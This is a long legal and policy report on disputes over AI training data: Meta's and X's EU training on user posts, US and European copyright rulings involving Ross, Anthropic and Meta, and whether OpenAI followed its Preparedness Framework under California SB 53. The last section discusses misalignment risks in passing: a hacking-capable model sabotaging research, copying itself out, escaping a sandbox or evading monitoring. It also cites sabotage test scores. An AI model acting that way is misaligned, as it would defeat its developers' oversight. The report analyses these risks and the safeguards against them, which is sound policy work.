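Meta revised its plan after the opinion, and the DPC made further recommendations after consulting the other European authorities. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. According to the DPC, it had by then made several changes:

- It notified all users and gave them more time to respond.
- It simplified the objection form and made sure that it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
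- It told users how to make all their published posts private, which also kept them out of the training data.
- It updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering both the training data and the model's answers.
- It updated its written assessments, including the one on legitimate interests.

The DPC listed a form that works everywhere as an improvement, which strongly suggests that the 2024 version was inadequate. Without the pause, Meta would probably have begun training while some people could not object properly.

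The DPC chose not to prohibit the training, but it did not formally approve the new plan and could still have found a violation later. It required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

### The Cologne judgment

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for an injunction on 12 May 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day after a summary review. Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. Meta had to prove that the training was necessary, but because the proceedings were urgent, it only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true. The organisation had limited its application to users' posts, so the court did not rule on Meta's plan to also use conversations with its AI.

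The judges accepted Meta's purpose of offering an assistant adapted to regional habits. They also held that failing to carry out a required impact assessment does not by itself make a company's use of data unlawful, although a regulator can fine the company for it.

On necessity, the consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also wanted Meta to justify every item of data. The judges replied that nobody could meet that condition, so imposing it would contradict the EDPB's view that legitimate interests can support training. They saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. Scraping the web would not provide the regional data that Meta wanted, and it would intrude more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not apply.

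The judges treated people differently depending on who had posted the data, when, and whether it was sensitive.

| Data | Could the person keep it out of training? | Why the judges allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts since 26 June 2024 | Yes | After Meta's announcement of 10 June 2024, the user had to expect it |
| A user's own earlier posts | Yes | The user could not have expected it, but could object or make the posts private |
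| Data about a person in someone else's posts | Only if the account holder acted | The effect on any one person was fairly small |
| Sensitive data that users posted about themselves | Yes | The user had manifestly made it public |
| Sensitive data about a person in someone else's posts | Only if the account holder acted | The ban applies only once that person asks for removal |

Meta therefore lost the argument about what its users expected for most of the period since Facebook's launch. It had pointed out that AI companies commonly scraped the web, but the judges held that an industry's possibly abusive habits do not determine what people can reasonably expect. Meta won on earlier posts because its users could object. The judges also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU had declared in the AI Act that it wanted to lead the world in safe and trustworthy AI.

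The reasoning is weaker for people who appear in other users' posts. A person in a friend's photograph could not object, and nobody could object for a school's or club's account. The judges accepted this because the posts were already public and information that appears only once in a huge dataset is unlikely to resurface unchanged. This argument is plausible for a passing mention, but less so for someone who appears in hundreds of posts.

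### Sensitive data about other people

The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's dataset would certainly contain sensitive data and quoted the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets. They acknowledged that the Court had refused to limit the ban on processing sensitive data to companies that seek it out. To permit the training anyway, they relied on a 2019 ruling about search engines. A search engine inevitably links to pages with sensitive data, so the Court of Justice had held that the ban applies to it only after someone asks for a link to be removed. The judges applied the same rule to AI training, as long as the company was not targeting sensitive data. They added that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

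An important flaw in the analogy is that a search engine can remove a link completely when someone asks, while a developer can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, as the judges acknowledged. Meta told them it would leave the data out of future training so that the information would fade. Someone whose relative has posted their diagnosis therefore has a much weaker remedy than under the 2019 ruling.

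The judges reasoned that a literal reading of the ban would make it unlawful to train a model on almost any large dataset, and they did not believe that the EU had intended this when it passed the AI Act. Because the Act does not address the point, they inferred that lawmakers saw no obstacle. But the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR untouched, as the judges had noted, so the omission is weak evidence of what the older law permits.

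### The critics' reply

Pesch made the same complaint about sensitive data and argued that the judges had underestimated the risks because they did not understand what Meta was building. The judgment does not mention Llama, Meta's general-purpose model, which other companies can build into their own products. Personal data may be easier to extract from such a model than from a single feature inside Facebook. The judges had set aside harms from the model's later use because they could not yet foresee them and because people could sue over them separately.

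Some of Pesch's other criticisms are about the hearing and rely on two unnamed people who attended, one of them from the consumer organisation's side. They told her the judges had indicated that they would probably have to follow the DPC, which had published its one-page statement the night before. They also said the judges thought that pooling Facebook and Instagram posts would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. In the judgment, the judges held instead that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, which Meta was not doing. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, so this change does not show that they were wrong. Pesch's criticisms of their published reasoning are stronger because anyone can check them.

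According to the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, accepted in principle that the training was necessary but questioned the use of details such as number plates and credit card numbers. He thought users could expect the training only from about 27 May 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025) cited press reports that he had begun urgent proceedings to stop the training in Germany for at least three months. He dropped the proceedings on 27 May, after the judgment, in favour of a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day.

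The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing, but the ruling carries limited weight as a precedent. PwC Legal explained that although nobody can appeal it, the court could reach a different conclusion in full proceedings.

### X trained first

The social network X, whose lead authority is also the DPC, did not wait and began using its European users' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Euronews (2024) reported that X changed its settings in July, about two months after the training began, so that users who did not want their posts used had to opt out.

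The Data Protection Commission (DPC) made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, arguing that X's training on users' posts put people's fundamental rights at risk. On 8 August, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) announced that X would suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The promise covered the data from those twelve weeks, according to *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (Irish Times, 2024). The promise did not settle whether X could lawfully train on later posts, and the judge did not rule on X's legal basis.

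Meta and X proposed much the same plan, to train on public posts unless the user opted out, and the same regulator objected to both within about two months. Meta had not yet used the data, so it lost time but could still change its plan, whereas X had to give up data it had already used. Consulting first also helped Meta in court, since the Cologne judges relied partly on the safeguards Meta had agreed with the regulators and noted that the DPC had not prohibited the training. But users had no part in those talks, and a regulator that has negotiated the safeguards may be reluctant to find later that they were inadequate.

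### Later rulings and the text of the GDPR

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried to stop Meta's training after it had begun. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed its application on 12 August 2025 because SOMI had known of the plan since April and waited too long. The judges did not decide whether the training was lawful. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into X's training of Grok, but there appears to be no ruling against Meta or X over training on users' posts.

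The EU has not yet changed the GDPR's text on training. If Parliament accepts the member states' proposal to allow training on sensitive data, developers will no longer need the Cologne judges' analogy with search engines. For now, Meta's use of sensitive data about people who did not post it themselves relies on a legal interpretation that only one court has accepted, in urgent proceedings.

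## Copyrighted text as training data: Ross Intelligence and Anthropic

In the United States, the main disputes over training data have been about copyright rather than privacy. Developers argue that copying text to train a model is fair use, which a court decides by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the harm to the work's market. Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup, lost this argument before a trial judge in 2025 and an appeals court in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, won the argument for training in June 2025 but lost it for the millions of pirated books it had kept. Two months later, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

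### Questions made from headnotes

Nobody owns American court opinions, so anyone can copy them. Thomson Reuters sells access to them through Westlaw, a research service whose editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion and links to the passage it summarises. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but add enough context for a reader who has not seen the opinion.

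Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to replace keyword searches. A lawyer would type a question in plain English, and the software would return relevant passages from about ten million opinions. It was not generative AI, because it did not write text. Ross needed many examples to train it to match questions with the passages that answer them.

Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with a subcontractor's help. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In effect, Ross's software learned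 from matches Westlaw's editors had made. According to Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a bot that scraped Westlaw text helped produce the memos. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross went through LegalEase to get what it could not license.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, but it kept defending its reading of the law. ROSS Intelligence (2025) summarised that reading in a petition to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Ross said it had applied statistical algorithms to about 21,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes (0.076%), and that its answers quoted only court opinions, so users never saw a headnote.

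### One judge, two opinions

Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as the trial judge in the District of Delaware, considered five motions for summary judgment in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023). Such motions ask a judge to decide an issue without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. He left the main questions to a jury, including whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. He thought fair use depended on what the software had done. Earlier software cases supported Ross if the software had only studied the language of the headnotes to learn how to find opinions, because the copying was then a step towards a new product. Those cases did not help Ross if it had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' drafting.

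On 11 February 2025, without a jury having heard the case, Bibas (2025) revised his own ruling in *Memorandum Opinion*. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, although the questions differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts one by one and found that Ross had copied 2,243 of these headnotes so plainly that no reasonable juror could disagree. They made up 79% of the batch and about 0.008% of Westlaw's headnotes. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in all 2,243 and that the copying was not fair use.

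Bibas reasoned that headnotes are original because the editor works like a sculptor, chiselling away the surrounding stone. He applied this even to a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word, because the editor chose which words to keep. *Westlaw and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) objected that looking at many headnotes had never once brought Michelangelo to mind. The criticism is fair, because anyone who quotes a sentence from a judgment has selected it, and copyright in the selection comes close to copyright in the law itself.

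Bibas found that two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market, weighed against Ross, and he gave market harm the most weight. Ross had meant to compete with Westlaw, and he thought it enough that the copying could also affect a potential market for AI training data. He added that "only non-generative AI is before me today". *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on the website of the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, objected that he had not explained why the difference between generative and non-generative AI should matter. It also objected that he had not discussed plagiarism detectors or the scanning of libraries for text analysis, where courts had allowed machines to copy whole works because nobody would read the copies.

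Bibas, an appeals judge, thought in 2023 that a jury could accept Ross's reading of the law, but sixteen months later he thought that no jury could. His change of mind suggests that the law was hard to predict when Ross made its choice.

### The Third Circuit, factor by factor

Bibas allowed Ross to appeal before the rest of the case went to trial. On 29 September 2026 a three-judge panel upheld his ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026). It was the first US appeals court decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

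The judges first held that the headnotes were original, because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. None of the 2,243 headnotes copied an opinion verbatim, so the judges left open whether one that did would be original. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) covers their reasoning on each fair use factor.

Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross had used them only in training. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But they called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a service that does the same. Ross also relied on the Google Books case, in which Google had scanned whole libraries, and on software cases that allowed programmers to copy code to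 make programs work together. The judges answered that Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. On the software cases, they wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", unlike necessity. The programmers had needed to copy, whereas Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

A court can describe the purpose of a use narrowly or broadly, and its choice often decides the result. Ross's purpose differed from Westlaw's if the court described it as giving an algorithm examples, but not if the court described it as helping lawyers find cases. The broader description was easy to choose because Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and hoped that law firms would switch, as some did.

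In a footnote, the judges also counted Ross's conduct against it, to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use. Ross had tried to access Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in the company, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had posed as a solo practitioner when asking about an account, and another had used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor.

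| Factor | Trial ruling, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against Ross | Against Ross |
| Nature of the work | For Ross | Slightly for Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual |
| Amount taken | For Ross, because users never saw the headnotes | Against Ross, because it took more than it needed |
| Harm to the market | Against Ross | Against Ross, because it was building a substitute |

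The judges ruled more strictly than Bibas on the amount taken. They treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed to copy any of them, so it did not matter that Ross had used less than a tenth of one percent of the headnotes. Ross also argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI development, but these arguments did not change the result.

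### "No more than an ordinary copyright case"

Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about whether the material was original and whether a direct competitor could use it for much the same purpose. She acknowledged that Ross's framing made it appear to be about the future of AI legal technology.

Rights holders welcomed the decision and expect it to reach further than the phrase "ordinary copyright case" suggests. Madigan (2026) argued this for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* (2026) similarly disputed the label because plaintiffs and judges may reuse the court's framing of fair use in other cases. Brinsa approved of the court's method but was more careful about the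 decision's reach. He wrote that anyone who reads it as a ruling on ChatGPT "is reading something that isn't there", and pointed out that Ross's system generated no text.

The fiercest criticism came from Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the judges got "merger" wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because protecting the sentence would give its owner control of the idea. The doctrine could naturally apply to a short, accurate statement of a legal rule. But the facts of this case weaken the objection. The copied headnotes differed noticeably from the opinions they summarised, so there was at least one other way to state each point, and Ross could have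 used the court's wording.

The decision is more relevant to generative AI than its facts suggest, because the judges considered the purpose of the finished product. A chatbot that answers legal questions in its own words also helps people find the law. A developer who trained one on Westlaw's headnotes would have some arguments that Ross lacked, but could not rely solely on having used the headnotes to train a model instead of showing them to customers.

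### Anthropic's two libraries

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic began collecting books in its first weeks as a company. In January or February 2021, Ben Mann, a cofounder, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site.

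Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but according to internal documents, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little of that slog as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

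These documents show that the company saved itself trouble and later saw a legal risk. They do not include a legal analysis from 2021 concluding that downloading pirated books was lawful. If Anthropic's lawyers wrote one, privilege would normally have kept it out of court. Alsup characterised the company as having "preferred to steal" the books. Because Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, he had to resolve doubtful points in favour of the authors, and a jury might have taken a milder view of the same emails.

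Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned books in what it called a "research library" and planned to store everything forever. Engineers copied selections from the library into the text mixtures they used to train models. They came to value well-written books most, because customers wanted Claude to write well. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, three authors whose books were in the library, sued Anthropic in August 2024 on behalf of themselves and other authors.

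### One use or several

Anthropic argued that it had made a single use of the books, to train language models. It said that training was fair use and that every earlier copy, including the pirated ones, was also lawful because it was reasonably necessary for training. The company asked Alsup to rule on this before he decided whether the authors could sue on behalf of a class. He refused to treat everything as one use and judged three acts separately.

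Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. For each training run, Anthropic made a working copy of a book, removed page numbers and repeated text, and converted the words into numbers called tokens. It copied the tokens many more times as the model learned statistical relationships between them. The authors argued that the finished model contained compressed copies of their books because it had memorised them. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic, because no infringing text had reached a user. Software filtered what people asked and what Claude answered, which he compared to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book anyone could see.

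The authors also argued that training a model is like teaching a person to write, and that they should be able to charge for it. Alsup answered that people have always read books, remembered them and written new ones without paying each time they recalled a passage. He said Bibas's ruling against Ross concerned a different situation, because Ross had trained a search tool on a rival search tool's material. On lost income, he accepted that a market for licensing books to AI companies might develop, but said it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as Kilpatrick Townsend quoted him.

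His comparison with human readers is the most vulnerable part of this reasoning. A person who learns to write from novels produces a few books in a lifetime, while Claude can produce text for millions of customers at once, so the effect on the market for novels could be different. He also found that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books, if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. That is hard to reconcile with the later decision against Ross, because in the Third Circuit's terms, using the books seems to have been easier rather than necessary. The cases differ, though, in that the Third Circuit asked for necessity after finding almost nothing transformative in what Ross did.

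Alsup held that scanning purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason than the one Anthropic offered. Anthropic had bought each print copy and could keep it. The scan replaced the paper original, took up less space and could be searched, and Anthropic did not share it outside the company, so the number of copies did not grow. Alsup also held that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book, even though the authors might have charged more for a digital edition. A company that kept the paper copy as well, or shared the scans, could not rely on this reasoning.

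Anthropic lost on its library of pirated books. Alsup held that building a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use and not a fair one. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. At the hearing, its lawyers had accepted that a fair use does not excuse piracy when the pirated copies are also kept for other purposes. Anthropic had also resisted disclosing which copies it had used for training, and it had taken back a spreadsheet on the subject that it had already given to the plaintiffs. Because Anthropic had to prove that its use was fair, Alsup counted the missing information against it.

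In a passage that did not decide the case, Judge William Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. If other courts adopt that view, a lawful training purpose will not excuse downloading pirated books. Anthropic may have recognized the problem when it switched to buying books in 2024, but it kept the pirated files, which made it very hard to defend its claim that the copies served only one use, training.

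### Seven million files and a $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup left the damages for the pirated library to a jury. In July 2025 he allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners whose books were in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror collections. To qualify, a book needed an identifying number such as an ISBN and a timely copyright registration. Applying these conditions and removing duplicates reduced more than seven million files to about 482,000 books.

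American copyright law sets an ordinary minimum of $750 in damages per work, along with the ceilings of $30,000 and $150,000. The owners do not have to prove that they lost money, so the amount Anthropic risked depended largely on the size of the class.

| Amount per book | When it would apply | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | The ordinary minimum | $361.5 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
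| $30,000 | The maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | The maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

The jury would have chosen a figure within the range. Anthropic could have argued for the minimum, since it could have bought an infringed book for the price of a paperback. The authors could have pointed to the emails about the "slog" and to a cofounder who knew the files were pirated. Anthropic had over a billion dollars in annual revenue at the time of the ruling, but damages in the middle of the range could have bankrupted it. The company agreed to settle in August 2025, about three months before the trial was due to start.

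The settlement came to about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. A judge gave it final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to share that with a publisher. At an assumed $20 a book, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each of the 482,000 books for less than $10 million. Those copies would have been as lawful as the ones it bought and scanned.

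Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. It does not license future training or cover anything Claude might reproduce. It ended the case before an appeals court could review either half of Alsup's ruling, so the finding that training is fair use remains a trial judge's opinion that does not bind other judges.

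### Meta wins on a thin record

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but for different reasons. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on their books, which Meta, like Anthropic, had taken from pirate libraries. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had presented no meaningful evidence of it.

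Chhabria said he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. He thought the writers suing Meta had made the wrong arguments. They claimed that Llama could repeat parts of their books, but it could not produce more than about fifty words of any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, which he rejected, as Alsup had. He thought they should have argued that a model can flood the market with competing books and so reduce sales of the originals, even without copying any passage. He expected this theory, now called market dilution, to succeed in many cases, and he criticised Alsup for dismissing it with a comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write.

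The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose, which is close to the reading that Alsup rejected. Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them. His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, because he had not certified a class. Another author with sales data and an economist's testimony could bring much the same claim against Meta and win.

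### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself copying, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what they prompted the chatbot to produce. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had to drop its main claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an illegal copy imported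 into the country. The High Court rejected this on 4 November because the model did not store any of the pictures, though Getty won a limited trade mark claim over imitations of its watermark. The Munich ruling was still open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

### How much of "training is fair use" survives

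| Part of the developers' reading | Status in the US | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot on books, with no infringing output and no proof of market harm | Upheld by two trial judges | *Bartz*, *Kadrey* |
| Scanning a purchased book and destroying the paper copy | Upheld by one trial judge | *Bartz* |
| Training a direct competitor on the source's own editorial text | Rejected by an appeals court | *Ross* |
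| Keeping pirated books in a permanent library | Rejected by one trial judge, then settled | *Bartz* |
| Downloading pirated books only to train on them | Trial judges disagree | *Bartz*, *Kadrey* |
| Training without paying into a possible market for licences | Trial judges disagree | *Ross* (2025) against *Bartz* and *Kadrey* |
| Training a model whose output floods the market | Undecided | Raised in *Kadrey* |
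| Training a chatbot that reproduces protected text | Undecided | Pending against Anthropic |

The consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI in New York may answer several open questions. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side, Sag (2026) urged that court on 29 October to follow the two California rulings. He would judge whether training is transformative by what a model produces under realistic conditions. He considers licensing on the scale of the internet impossible, and he thinks market dilution harms authors as a group, which a copyright in one particular book is poorly suited to remedy. On piracy, he takes a position between those of the two California judges. He would not treat a company's use of unsavoury sources as a separate use, but he would let a court consider it when assessing market harm. This would let judges address the lost sale without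 putting the whole training run at risk, but companies might then pay little for piracy, because the harm from one missing sale is small.

Anthropic's own reading is also back in court, in a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes the company's April 2026 defence. Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause Claude to produce any lyrics. Alsup had written that authors would have a different case if infringing text reached users, and the publishers say that infringing lyrics did. At a hearing on 21 October, the publishers' judge, Eumi Lee, appeared open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported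 that she had called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get a clear account of which outputs were in dispute.

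## OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework under California law

OpenAI's own safety framework required certain safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them. If the accusation was right, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

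### A voluntary plan with a penalty attached

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework, describe its compliance truthfully, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the Attorney General sues over a breach, a court sets a penalty of up to $1 million based on the severity of the breach.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute, in AGORA's text, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

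Beyond that, the company decides what to promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

A company can also choose which of its documents the law will hold it to. Anthropic had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, that the new document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that its own framework was a voluntary document outside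 SB 53, but in the replies Nolan reported, it argued only about what the framework meant.

### What "High" was supposed to trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help.

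GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in this category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model on 5 February, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But OpenAI could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI therefore applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

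For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft, prevent outsiders from misusing it, and guard against misalignment, which means the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning OpenAI's own use of the model. A model with strong hacking skills could sabotage the company's research or copy itself out of its systems. This was a practical concern because OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training.

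OpenAI described its theft and misuse protections at length. On misalignment, it reported that it had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It admitted that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. In a note, OpenAI explained why it thought it did not need that report yet. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for every High cybersecurity model. It said it had meant to require them only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

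### Two readings of one table

The framework's table of thresholds lists the risks a capability creates in one column and the safeguards it triggers in another. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to escape a sandbox or get past monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

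Other parts of the framework give OpenAI's reading some support. The framework tells staff to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment, and the table describes the misalignment risk only for autonomous models. A separate list of capabilities OpenAI was still researching includes long-range autonomy, with a "potential response" of requiring a misalignment report if the model is also High in a tracked category. In OpenAI's view, the two passages describe the same rule.

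The best evidence that the wording was unclear is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical post from April 2025, ten months before the dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, and added that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger. Its author was an outsider who considered OpenAI untrustworthy on safety and had no reason to invent an excuse for it.

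An appendix to the framework suggests that models without long-range autonomy are not exempt. It lists five claims that OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the misalignment risk. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act on its own. If models without long-range autonomy were exempt, this claim would serve no purpose for cybersecurity, because OpenAI could never truthfully make it about a model to which the safeguards applied. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must show that it has dealt with the risk for every High cybersecurity model, and may do so by proving that the model lacks autonomy.

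Under the critics' reading, OpenAI therefore needed evidence that the model was not autonomous, while under its own reading it needed no safeguards until it had evidence that the model was autonomous.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in hacking skill because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that a company that cannot rule out a High capability has to treat the model as High. He concluded that the framework "was not ambiguous" and that OpenAI had violated it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, so Calvin was not a neutral reader of the law.

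### How autonomous was the model?

The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. This is a higher bar than working on code for hours. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or fixed threshold for this ability, and relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks.

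| Evidence | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Bearing on long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3%, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Suggests more autonomy, but involves no attack |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | Completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios; GPT-5.2-Codex completed about half | OpenAI itself saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| US government testers | Steady progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours | Suggests endurance, though experts ran the tests |
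| CyScenarioBench, run by the security firm Irregular | Solved no challenges | The strongest evidence against |
| Sabotage tests by Apollo Research | 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2 | Shows skill in short tasks, on instruction |

A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

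The evidence does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could run an attack alone. Its failures on CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and recovery over several stages of an attack, suggest that it probably could not do so reliably. But the critics' reading requires showing that the model lacked the capability, and these results fall well short of that. OpenAI's position on autonomy is defensible only if its own reading of the framework is right.

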